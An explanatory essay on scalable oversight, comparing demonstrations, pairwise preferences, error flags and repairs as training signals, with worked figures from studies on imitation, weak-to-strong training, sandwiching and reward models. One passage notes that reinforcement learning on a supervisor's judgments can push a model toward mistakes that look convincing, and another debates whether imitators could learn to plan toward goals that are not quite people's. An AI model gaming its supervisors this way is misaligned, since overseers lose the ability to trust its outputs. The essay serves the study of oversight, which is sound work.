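# Demonstrations, preferences and corrections as oversight signals for tasks beyond human skill

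## What a supervisor can still provide when a task is too hard for them

In machine learning, supervision is the information people give a model about what it should produce. People mostly supervise language models by writing good answers for them to imitate (demonstrations), saying which of two answers is better (pairwise preferences), or pointing out mistakes in an answer and perhaps fixing them (corrections). The supervisor is whoever gives this signal, which in some experiments is a weaker model standing in for a person.

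Human supervision works best when the supervisor knows the task better than the model does, which is true of fewer tasks as models improve. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. Much of it starts from the observation that a supervisor who can't do a task may still be able to give useful feedback on it. For example, a person who could never write a certain program may still notice that it crashes.

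### Four signals for one function

A small programming task illustrates the differences. The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path only if it is inside a directory called "/safedir". Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave it to human programmers in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, and McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) later used it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* to show a mistake by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's function converts the path to its absolute form and checks whether the text starts with "/safedir", so it wrongly accepts "/safedir_other/passwords.txt". The check also fails for symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, because a link inside "/safedir" can point anywhere on the machine.

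Professionals also make this mistake. NIST's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes the same kind of prefix flaw in a file server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The flaw's severity score is 7.3, which counts as high.

A *demonstration* is a complete worked attempt, for instance:

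```python
import os

def open_safely(path):
    root = os.path.realpath("/safedir")
    target = os.path.realpath(path)
    if os.path.commonpath([root, target]) != root:
        raise PermissionError("outside the permitted directory")
    return open(target)
```

Here `realpath` follows links to the file's true location, and `commonpath` compares whole directory names instead of letters. To produce this code, the supervisor has to know about both traps before starting, because there is nothing on the page yet to reveal them. In the study by Perry and colleagues, 29% of the 14 people working without an AI assistant wrote a secure version, compared with 12% of the 33 who had a 2022 assistant. The shares fall to 21% and 6% if we count only secure functions that also opened the permitted files. Most participants were students and the study didn't require any security knowledge, so these figures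 describe ordinary programmers, not security specialists.

For a *pairwise preference*, the supervisor compares ChatGPT's version with the one above and says which is better, without having to give a reason. The skill required is comparison. Both versions open "/safedir/notes.txt" and refuse "/etc/passwd", so a supervisor who tries only the obvious cases will find no difference and choose based on the comments or length, or at random. If both versions have the same flaw, a preference between them gives no information about it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human preferences, lets annotators report that neither response is valid and leaves such pairs out of training.

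An *error flag* is a statement that points out a fault, such as "the prefix test also accepts /safedir_other". The supervisor doesn't have to supply a fix, but does have to find the fault unprompted, in code that runs and looks fine. This can be slow. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' Python experience and took around fifty minutes per example.

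A *repair* changes the output to remove the mistake, here by replacing the prefix test. Repairing a mistake takes more than detecting it. CriticGPT, a model that McAleese and colleagues trained to write critiques (lists of claimed mistakes), flagged both holes in ChatGPT's code and recommended `commonpath` or a more robust check. Used on its own in that code, `commonpath` blocks "/safedir_other" but does nothing about links, so the specific fix CriticGPT recommended closes only one of the two holes it flagged.

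*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) groups this kind of correction with demonstrations, as instruction, because the person has to imagine behavior that isn't there yet. The worse the output, the more they have to imagine. When Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hired people to edit model answers in *HelpSteer3*, they left out the answers that most annotators had rated unhelpful, since an editor would have had to rewrite those from scratch, which amounts to writing a demonstration.

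### From signal to training

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on demonstrations. It makes the model more likely to produce each token (a word or part of one) that the supervisor wrote, given the task and the preceding tokens. This also makes the model more likely to reproduce any flaws in the demonstration.

A model can't imitate a preference such as "the second one is better", so developers first use preferences to train a reward model, which reads a task and an output and returns a score. For each pair of outputs, training pushes the preferred output's score above the other's. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that comparisons are a way to cope with people's inconsistent scoring. A trained reward model also reduces how often developers need to ask people for judgments. In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and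 training makes the kinds of answer that score well more probable.

OpenAI combined these methods in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations, train a reward model on comparisons, and then run reinforcement learning against the reward model's score. They can repeat the last two steps with new comparisons. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also covers rejection sampling, where developers fine-tune on the best-scoring of many outputs, and direct alignment, which trains on preference data without a separate reward model.

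Corrections can be used in training in more than one way. A repaired output can serve as a demonstration, or as the preferred response in a pair where the original is the rejected one. Wang and colleagues gathered written feedback on 81,642 responses and human edits of 14,461, then trained one model to write feedback and another to edit in response to it. The editing model often copied the original unchanged, because human editors leave most of a text alone and a copy already matches most of the target. To counter this, the team added pairs in which a good edit is preferred to an unedited copy. Error flags can likewise teach a model to write flags, or they can train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and not only the result.

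In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) trained one robot reward model on all three signals. A person guides a robot arm through attaching a chair leg, pushes the arm to correct part of its motion, or ranks several attempts. The reward model learns to score what the person did, or ranked higher, above the alternatives. Each signal can then be treated as evidence that one output is better than another. The person has to produce the better output when giving a demonstration or correction, but only has to recognize it among the model's outputs when giving a preference. Preferences can therefore remain useful when a task is too hard to demonstrate, provided the supervisor can see which output is better.

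### How a task can exceed its supervisor

"Too hard" covers several situations, and they leave the supervisor with different things to offer.

Sometimes the supervisor cannot do the task but can recognize a good result. Someone who could not write the file function might still test each version on a list of tricky paths, including a sibling directory and a link, and see which version handles them correctly. Training on preferences depends on this gap between doing a task and judging the result. McAleese and colleagues describe judging AI output as typically faster and easier than producing an ideal output, though they expect models to reach a point where even seasoned experts cannot judge reliably.

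Sometimes the supervisor can check only parts. A reviewer who knows that ".." in a path climbs to the parent directory, and has never heard of symbolic links, can truthfully report that the function handles "..". That is worth having, and it does not amount to a pass. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, worked out what such partial knowledge is worth on multiple-choice questions. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease and still be sure that it isn't a heart disease. Their protocol sends each question to a randomly chosen specialist who is responsible for one of the *K* options and answers only yes or no. Take the questions that got a "no", and let *q* be the share of them on which the AI system avoided the excluded option. A wrong answer lands on the excluded option only once in *K* − 1 times, so the system's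 accuracy is

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options and *q* at 90%, the formula gives an accuracy of 70% without anyone having to supply a right answer. At that accuracy, it takes about 3.9 exclusions to match the precision of one ordinary label. The formula also assumes every "no" is correct, and it needs a fixed set of options, which a piece of code doesn't have.

Another way to use partial ability is to split the task until the supervisor can handle every part. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed that a person break a question into subquestions, let copies of the model answer them, and combine the answers into a training target for the next model. The method worked on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. But a hand-written algorithm did the splitting,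 so the experiment did not test whether people can split up real work this way.

Sometimes the supervisor can neither do the task nor judge it. Christiano and colleagues give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. A person might judge the results after some years, but that is very slow feedback. Difficulty alone does not put a task in this group. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, points out that the Go program AlphaGo Zero probably plays moves that top players couldn't reliably recognize as good. Its training didn't need them to, because the rules of Go determine who won. The problem arises in tasks like health advice, which have no such rules for scoring the result.

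### Two kinds of mistake, and who shares them

A supervisor who passes ChatGPT's file function as secure makes a false accept, which rewards the flaw in training. If the supervisor instead marks the `realpath` version as wrong, perhaps because the calls look unfamiliar, that is a false reject, and it steers the model away from good work.

A supervisor's overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the model's mistakes they catch. If 90% of a model's outputs are right, a supervisor who approves everything without reading it is 90% accurate but catches no mistakes. That supervisor's accuracy rises as the model improves, so false accepts need to be counted separately, as a share of the wrong outputs.

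It also matters whether supervisors make the same mistakes. Suppose nine judges are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are random, meaning that one judge's slip has nothing to do with another's. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are:

P = Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(9−*k*), summed over *k* = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.90.

If judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of nine is right about 90% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 about 98%. If they all misjudge the same 30% of items, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many judges vote. The "/safedir_other" hole seems to produce this kind of shared error, since reviewers who have never encountered such a hole will all miss it.

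In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), combining people's answers improved accuracy much more on one task than on another. Four people answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and were right 57.2% of the time on average, while a vote weighted by their stated confidence was right 66.0% of the time. Four people also answered questions from QuALITY, a set of reading tests on stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes for each, and voting raised accuracy only from 48.6% to 50.0%. A plausible reason is that different people know different exam subjects, whereas nobody can finish the story in five minutes and everyone lacks much the same information, though this is a guess because only four people did each task.

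Common ways of cleaning data assume that errors are random. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per task and kept the three that agreed most, because the outliers they inspected tended to be mistaken. This is a sensible way to remove careless errors, but if only one annotator in five can see a fault, it discards the only correct judgment.

### Measuring reliability without the right answer

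Measuring any of these error rates requires something to check the supervisor against, and nothing is available for a task that is beyond everybody. Cotra proposed using tasks that are beyond some people but not others, an idea she called sandwiching. *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces an earlier version to Irving and Askell in 2019. The model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by any method they like, except that they may not use anything from the experts, including existing written material. They stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts look at the result only after that, so the test covers the non-experts' confidence as well as their work.

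Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version on the same two tests. They used known answers in place of experts and let participants question a chat model freely.

| Share of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

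People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but well short of the experts. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since only 81% of answers were right on the MMLU questions where the group's vote reached the highest possible confidence. Two features of the design probably inflated the result. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which no supervisor of a superhuman system would, and the researchers dropped one person per task for scoring too well unaided to count as a non-expert. *Confirmation bias* also notes that in other studies, the benefits of people working with AI depend heavily on the task.

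*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to a less clearly defined problem, in which the non-expert is a user who wants a piece of software but can neither specify it fully nor check it. An expert who did not help produce the plan for the software evaluates it, and success is measured by how close non-expert supervision comes to what expert supervision would have achieved.

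Sandwiching requires experts who are better than the model at the task. For models that outperform every human, Cotra bets that methods that let weaker supervisors match stronger ones across many fields and skill levels have no particular reason to stop working just past the best human. This is reasonable for a model slightly better than the experts, but much less reassuring for one far beyond them, because the tests would never have revealed mistakes that all humans share.

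Experiments are cheaper when a small model replaces the human supervisor, as in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A larger model trains on the small model's labels, and its performance is compared with that of a copy trained on correct answers. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the small model and that copy that the larger model closes when trained on the weak labels. Any two models of unequal ability can be used, and results come quickly because no one has to wait for annotators. However, a small model may make different kinds of mistakes from people, or make them on different items. One follow-up the paper suggests is to have third-graders write the labels.

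## Demonstrations: how imitation works and where its ceiling lies

Models sometimes beat the people or models they imitate, but only under certain conditions. If copying people never made a model better than those people, as one might expect, demonstrations would be useless for tasks beyond human skill.

### What the objective copies

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, write it as

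L(θ) = −E[ Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁* … *yₜ₋₁*) ], summed over the positions *t* in the demonstration.

Here *x* is the task, *yₜ* is the token at position *t*, *p* is the probability the model assigns to that token given the earlier ones, and E is the average over all demonstrations. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to what the demonstrator wrote. For a single choice, the loss is −Σ *f*(*y*) log *p*(*y*), where *f*(*y*) is how often demonstrators choose *y*. This is smallest when *p* equals *f*, so a perfect imitator makes each choice as often as its demonstrators do.

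The formula does not depend on whether the demonstration is right. In the study by Perry and colleagues, 71% of the people working without an assistant failed to write a secure version of the file function. A model that fitted their code perfectly would also fail 71% of the time. It would learn their security holes along with their Python, because both are in the same tokens and the loss does not distinguish between them.

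### Long tasks

Mistakes matter more as demonstrations get longer. Suppose a demonstrator gets each step right 95% of the time, one step's error has nothing to do with another's, and the task has 20 steps. The whole demonstration is right with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

A supervisor who gets each step right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of producing a fully correct 20-step demonstration. At 95% per step and 100 steps, the chance is 0.6%. A supervisor can therefore look competent at every step and still hardly ever produce a fully correct demonstration. The calculation assumes that nobody fixes mistakes, so people who run their code or reread their proof will do better.

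Imitation also suffers from a mismatch between training and use, which Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*. Demonstrations cover only the situations the demonstrator got into. After a slip, the model may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, where another slip is more likely. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, a 20-step task contains one wrong step on average when each slip affects only its own step, and 7.8 when every step after the first slip also goes wrong.

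A family of methods called DAgger deals with this by letting the model act and then asking a person for the right action in the situations it reached. The person has to know the right action in those situations, but as Jiang and colleagues point out, someone who can't complete a task may still know the right action for some of its steps.

For language models, the type of error seems to matter a lot. Chandra and colleagues cite experiments by Havrilla and Iyer in which models tolerated many isolated errors in their training data, such as a single miscalculation, but even a few errors that corrupted all the later steps did serious harm.

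### How chess models beat the players they imitate

A perfect imitator can't beat the best of its demonstrators if each of them was equally likely to have answered any given question. Its probabilities are the average of theirs, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest one. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this and then shows that adjusting the model's probabilities before sampling can get around this limit.

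Language models have a setting called temperature, τ, which is usually applied by raising each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 40% of chess players find the right move in a position, while the other 60% split evenly among six different blunders. A model that imitates these players chooses the right move 40% of the time at τ = 1, 73% at τ = 0.5, and 98% at τ = 0.25. A low temperature thus acts as a vote among the demonstrators, which the most popular option wins.

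Zhang and colleagues tested this with small models trained on human games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a chosen rating. The models received only lists of moves, without a board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to get a rating, and forfeited a game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries. With the sampling temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500.

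The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't beat them. The researchers' explanation is that a 1000-rated player plays roughly like a 1500-rated player who makes random blunders, but random blunders don't account for the gap between 1500- and 2000-rated players. Consistent with this explanation, the moves in the stronger players' games varied less in positions that came up often. But most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so this check is weak evidence about the middle of the game.

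Lowering the temperature helped mainly in a small number of positions. It raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

### When demonstrators share a mistake

The same vote makes performance worse if people make the same mistake. If the 60% who miss the right move all play the same blunder, the low-temperature model plays it every time and does worse than the average of the people it learned from.

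An experiment in *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) incidentally shows this. They trained models on answers from three simulated annotators, one right 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time, with one annotator's answer per question. Each answer label is a very short demonstration, and overall 37% of the labels were right. PIQA, a test of everyday physics, has two options per question, so annotators who get a question wrong all give the same answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on these labels produced a model that was right on 26% of PIQA questions, less often than the labels it was trained on. With correct labels, the same model reached 78%.

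Demonstrators who know different things could help against shared mistakes. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using facts about fictional people and places so that the model couldn't have seen them before. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs from their partly false beliefs. When each expert had 20% of the facts right and the errors were random, a model trained on 100 experts got over 80% right. In another version, each expert knew particular areas and wrote more about those. Given enough experts, the model came close to perfect even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts.

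Abreu and colleagues present the second result as a way to overcome common misconceptions. It works if the people who hold a misconception mostly don't write about that subject. This may be true of internet writing about law and cryptography, but paid annotators answer whatever question comes next. The simulated experts' false beliefs also appear to be random substitutions made separately for each expert. If so, the experiment tests uneven knowledge more than a mistake that everyone makes.

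Their third experiment uses questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who composed a song and another where that composer was born, and the question asks for the birthplace of the song's composer. A model trained on 80,000 examples of two-part facts, each from within a single expert's area, correctly answered 34% of the questions that cut across areas, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. It answered over 60% correctly when it wrote out the intermediate fact first. So an imitator can produce an answer that none of its demonstrators knew, at least when the demonstrations contain all the parts.

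### Weak teachers and wrong answers

Recent language models write out their reasoning, called a trace, before they answer, and developers often train one model to imitate another's traces. This makes it easy to test how bad demonstrations affect a model trained on them.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, trained larger models on the traces of smaller ones. In one pairing, a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters scored 59.0% on a standard set of competition mathematics problems, and a student with 7 billion initially scored 60.2%. Training on all of the teacher's traces raised the student's score to 71.2%. Training only on traces with correct final answers raised it to 79.0%, close to the 80.2% it reached through reinforcement learning.

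The paper's headline figure is that weak supervision recovers about 94% of the gain from reinforcement learning. It is calculated like PGR, with the reinforcement-learning result as the upper end:

(79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0) ≈ 94%.

But this figure is for the filtered traces, and filtering requires an answer key, which a supervisor who can't do the task doesn't have. Without the filter, the figure is 58%. The teachers' weakness also differed from that of a person attempting a task beyond their skill, since the teachers had already been trained with reinforcement learning on problems with known answers.

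Training on all the traces of a much weaker teacher, a model with half a billion parameters that scored 32.2% by itself, lowered the same student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%. The formula still gives a recovery of 41% because it measures progress from the teacher's score, not the student's starting score.

Yuan and colleagues also trained students only on traces that ended in a wrong answer. These are average scores over five tests, four of them in mathematics:

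| Student and teacher (billions of parameters) | Before training | All traces | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 1.5 | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| 14 and 7 | 35.9% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| 32 and 14 | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

Wrong traces were nearly as useful as the unfiltered set, though correct ones were best for every student. (The authors write that wrong traces beat the unfiltered set for the smallest student, but their own table has it the other way round.)

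The students probably learned a way of working more than they learned mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 71.2% on the competition problems when its teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, and 67.2% when its teacher was a 32-billion-parameter model without that training. If the students did mainly learn a way of working, their ceiling depends on what they picked up in earlier training, and the demonstrations only have to bring that out.

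A wrong final answer also doesn't mean the reasoning is worthless. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer traces from one model and found only minor problems in six. Of ten traces with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed. In one of these, the model had to count the ways to choose four courses under certain conditions. It split the problem into overlapping cases and got the right answer, 9, by luck.

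The same team tested the effect of training on reasoning that really is bad. They fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using traces from a model with 27 billion. Traces with correct answers brought its accuracy to 23%, and ordinary wrong-answer traces to 19%. They then had the larger model write deliberately nonsensical solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. Accuracy was 18% when these replaced a quarter of the data, 14% when they replaced half, and 8% when they replaced all of it, which is below the model's 12% before fine-tuning. Precision also matters. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with given operands, correct traces took the model to 36% and wrong ones only to 16%.

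Other results on filtering disagree. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on all of about 1,000 traces gave 50.0% on the AIME25 mathematics contest, against 43.3% for training on only the 421 traces with correct answers. The contest has only 30 problems, so this gap is about two problems, but the gap on a second contest was wider (53.3% against 33.3%). Filtering also cut the data by more than half and removed mostly long attempts at hard problems. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), the correct-only traces gave the best results in every category. Much of the apparent benefit of keeping wrong traces may come from adding more problems, and harder ones, to the training data.

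*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) trained models on question-answering data that paired right answers with wrong reasoning. Their final answers were as good as those of models trained on correct reasoning, or better, but their intermediate steps were worse. A supervisor who checks only final answers wouldn't notice the worse reasoning.

### Weighting demonstrators by skill

If some demonstrators are better than others, it would help to know which. The method in *REALM* estimates this during training, without an answer key. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

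P(label = *y*) = β × *p*(*y*) + (1 − β) / *K*,

where *K* is the number of options and β is the skill of the annotator who gave the label. Training adjusts β for each annotator along with the model. If someone's labels keep clashing with what the model predicts, their β falls toward zero and their labels stop having much influence.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested their method on real labels marking whether Wikipedia comments contain a personal attack. They kept only the 150 workers who agreed least with the reference answers and the 150 who agreed most. The method reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for majority voting and 96.3% for training on the reference answers. As we'd expect, it made no difference on a dataset from trained raters of similar quality.

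It even reached 76% on the PIQA labels that had made ordinary fine-tuning go wrong, although most of those labels were incorrect. The labels alone can't explain this, because a model whose answers matched the two bad annotators would have fitted more of them. Earlier training had probably already made the model more likely to choose the right answers. Otherwise, I would expect the method to follow the mistaken majority and rate the one accurate annotator as less reliable. The method also needs a fixed list of options, so it doesn't carry over directly to essays or programs.

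### When the model can't copy the demonstrator

The model's abilities can also limit imitation, as the demonstrator's skill does. Paul Christiano's *Against mimicry* considers a "copycat" AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. He doesn't think a user's lack of skill is a fatal problem, because the user could demonstrate with help from another AI system. He worries more that people and machines are good at different things.

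His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds, and it can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

The fine-tuning loss has this flaw. For the block task it is

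−0.95 log *p*(fast success) − 0.05 log *p*(failure).

The robot can't raise the probability of a fast success, so it can reduce the loss only by failing more often. Slow success doesn't appear in the formula, because the person never demonstrated it. Christiano's fallback is to give up on pure imitation and maximize something instead, such as a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behavior.

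*Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post proposing to build safe AI by imitating people, attributes such failures to too little data or a poor learning method, and argues that a good predictor will learn every human behavior it is able to learn. This doesn't answer the block example, where more data wouldn't make the robot any faster. It is a better answer for language models, which can produce any text a person can and are usually limited by what they have learned. A commenter objects that an accurate imitator has to reproduce human quirks unrelated to the task, so developers may find it cheaper to train a system on the task directly. The author responds that the imitator only needs to predict people in the situations they will actually face.

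In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes his own solution: the person demonstrates in a way that the machine can copy. An evaluator tries to tell the person's attempts from the machine's. The person and the machine each try to pass for the other, while the person also tries to complete the task. In the block example, the person would learn to stack slowly. The scheme can only teach tasks that both can do in ways similar enough that the evaluator can't tell them apart.

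Chandra and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, but without the evaluator. They had the 27-billion-parameter model paraphrase human-written mathematics solutions without changing their content. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised the 2-billion-parameter model's score from 17% to 20% and a 9-billion-parameter model's from 30% to 37%. The originals were already correct, so the improvement presumably came from wording that was easier for the models to learn.

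### What demonstrations are still good for

Reinforcement learning on a supervisor's judgments rewards a model even when the supervisor misses its mistakes, so training can push the model to search for mistakes that look convincing. Imitation has the clear advantage of not creating this incentive, although the model may still copy the demonstrator's mistakes.

Researchers disagree about how safe this makes imitation. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments that a very capable imitator of humans could cause human extinction. By contrast, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that because people make decisions partly by planning, a model that imitates those decisions well may learn to plan. It could then plan better than people do, toward goals that aren't quite theirs. In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, the post's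 author objects that a superhuman planner would predict human behavior badly, so training would weed it out. A critic replies that a neural network might learn to plan first and learn the human limits on planning only later, which would leave a dangerous period in between.

Any advantage imitation offers may not survive later training. During reinforcement learning, developers commonly penalize a model for drifting too far from its imitative starting point. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this penalty is not a reliable safeguard.

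Demonstrations also make later feedback possible. As Yuan and colleagues note, reinforcement learning only works if the model sometimes finds a correct solution by itself. Suppose it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. A batch of 64 attempts then has a 0.6% chance of including at least one success. If imitation raises the success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 96%. The demonstrations don't have to be very good, as long as they get the model to produce some attempts worth rewarding. So a supervisor who does a task badly may still be able to help in a way that a supervisor who only judges attempts can't.

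However, people can't demonstrate a skill that nobody has. Averaging removes random errors, but Zhang and colleagues stress that this isn't evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can combine what different people know, but their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. Giving the demonstrator an AI assistant moves the limit to what the two can do together, but the assistant's abilities also need a source. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano expects that imitation may stop working as tasks get harder, and that developers will then replace it or add other methods.

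## Pairwise preferences and the claim that judging is easier than doing

Preferences help with tasks beyond the supervisor's skill only if judging a result is easier than producing it. This is true of only some tasks, and the difficulty of the work matters less than how easily someone can check the result.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose outputs A and B have scores *a* and *b*. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a supervisor prefers A as

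P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

If the scores are equal, this is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the supervisors' choices more probable. The loss for one comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the formula gave to the supervisor's choice. A training step raises the preferred output's score in proportion to 1 − P and lowers the other's by the same amount, so the choices the formula rated least probable have the largest effect.

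If A has a score of 0 and B has a score of 1, A has a 27% chance of winning. If the supervisor prefers A, a step size of 0.5 raises A's score by 0.5 × 0.73 ≈ 0.37 points and lowers B's by the same amount, so A's chance of winning the next comparison rises to 43%. If the supervisor prefers B, as expected, each score moves by only 0.13 points, and B's chance rises from 73% to 78%. In practice a neural network computes both scores, so one comparison also shifts the scores of similar outputs.

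The formula implies that people almost never get obvious cases wrong, but people sometimes press the wrong button. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) allows for this by assuming that the supervisor answers at random 10% of the time. When the better output leads by five points, this assumption cuts the effect of a mistaken choice to about a ninth of what it would otherwise be.

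Random mistakes do limited harm. If supervisors choose the better of two outputs 70% of the time, its score ends up about 0.85 points higher after enough comparisons. But if a hidden flaw leads 70% of them to choose the worse output, that output gets the 0.85-point lead, and more comparisons only make the wrong estimate more precise.

### What a preference leaves out

A choice between two outputs doesn't include the reason for it. A supervisor who prefers the `commonpath` version of the file function may have tried it on "/safedir_other", or may just like its error message. Either reason produces the same training label. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions by searching the web. Their labelers could add notes on the answers they compared, but the reward model learned only from the final rating of better, worse or equally good.

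A reward model has to infer the reasons for people's preferences from many comparisons, and it can pick up the wrong ones. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people make small edits that improved summaries. The larger of two reward models preferred the edited version 83% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people did (84%). But the model had learned to favor length more than people did. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred the edited version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

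A preference also doesn't show where the fault is. If one 20-step proof is worse than another because of step 12, the label covers all 20 steps, and only further comparisons can reveal which step mattered. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) emphasizes that this has an advantage for the supervisor, who can prefer a won game of Go to a lost one without knowing which moves decided them. The learning algorithm has to work that out.

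Finally, both outputs may be wrong. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 points to every score doesn't change the result, and comparisons alone can't establish which score is good enough. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good, and trained the reward model to give each a 50% chance of being preferred. Allowing ties doesn't solve the problem, because two equally secure file functions would get the same label as two equally insecure ones.

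### Why judging might be easier

Leike and colleagues base their research plan on the assumption that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." They point out that writing an excellent research paper takes expertise, brilliance and hard work, while many peer reviewers routinely assess papers. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples such as Sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check, and a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write although almost anyone can quickly see whether it works.

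Leike and colleagues also draw an analogy with computer science. Suppose we want a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. With 20 points there can be about 60 quadrillion round trips, and no known method finds one that works quickly in every large network. To check a proposed trip, we only have to follow its 20 links and make sure that no point repeats. Problems whose solutions are quick to check belong to a class called NP, and most computer scientists believe that some of them can't be solved quickly.

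The paper acknowledges an exception for tasks with very few possible outputs, such as yes-or-no questions. If one answer is "yes" and the other is "no", choosing the better answer is the same as answering the question. According to the paper, asking for an explanation makes judging easier than answering again, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This is plausible for a proof with short steps, but less so for a medical diagnosis, where a wrong explanation may sound as good as a right one to anyone who isn't a doctor.

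### A backflip, summaries and web answers

The best-known early success is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. A person would find it very hard to demonstrate a backflip by controlling the robot's joints, but can easily see which of two clips looks more like one. In Christiano and colleagues' method, a person compares clips one or two seconds long, and the reward model keeps learning from new choices while the robot trains. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

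The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and since there was no score for backflips, the evidence that the method worked is a video. They also tested it on tasks with known scores, mostly using contractors given one or two sentences of instructions. On simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons produced results nearly as good as those from training on the true score. Video games were harder. On Qbert, 5,500 human comparisons didn't get the program past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

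Stiennon and colleagues applied pairwise preferences to text rather than robots. They fine-tuned models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then trained them further on about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated the users, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from writing longer summaries, but a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters still won about 65% of comparisons after an adjustment for length.

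All the models generated text at temperature zero, a setting much like the one that let chess models beat the players they imitated. Here the models trained by imitation still did worse than the people they imitated. This may be because Reddit users tend to leave out the same kinds of information, and taking the most common choice among them can't correct a shared weakness. The models trained on feedback improved most in their coverage of important information.

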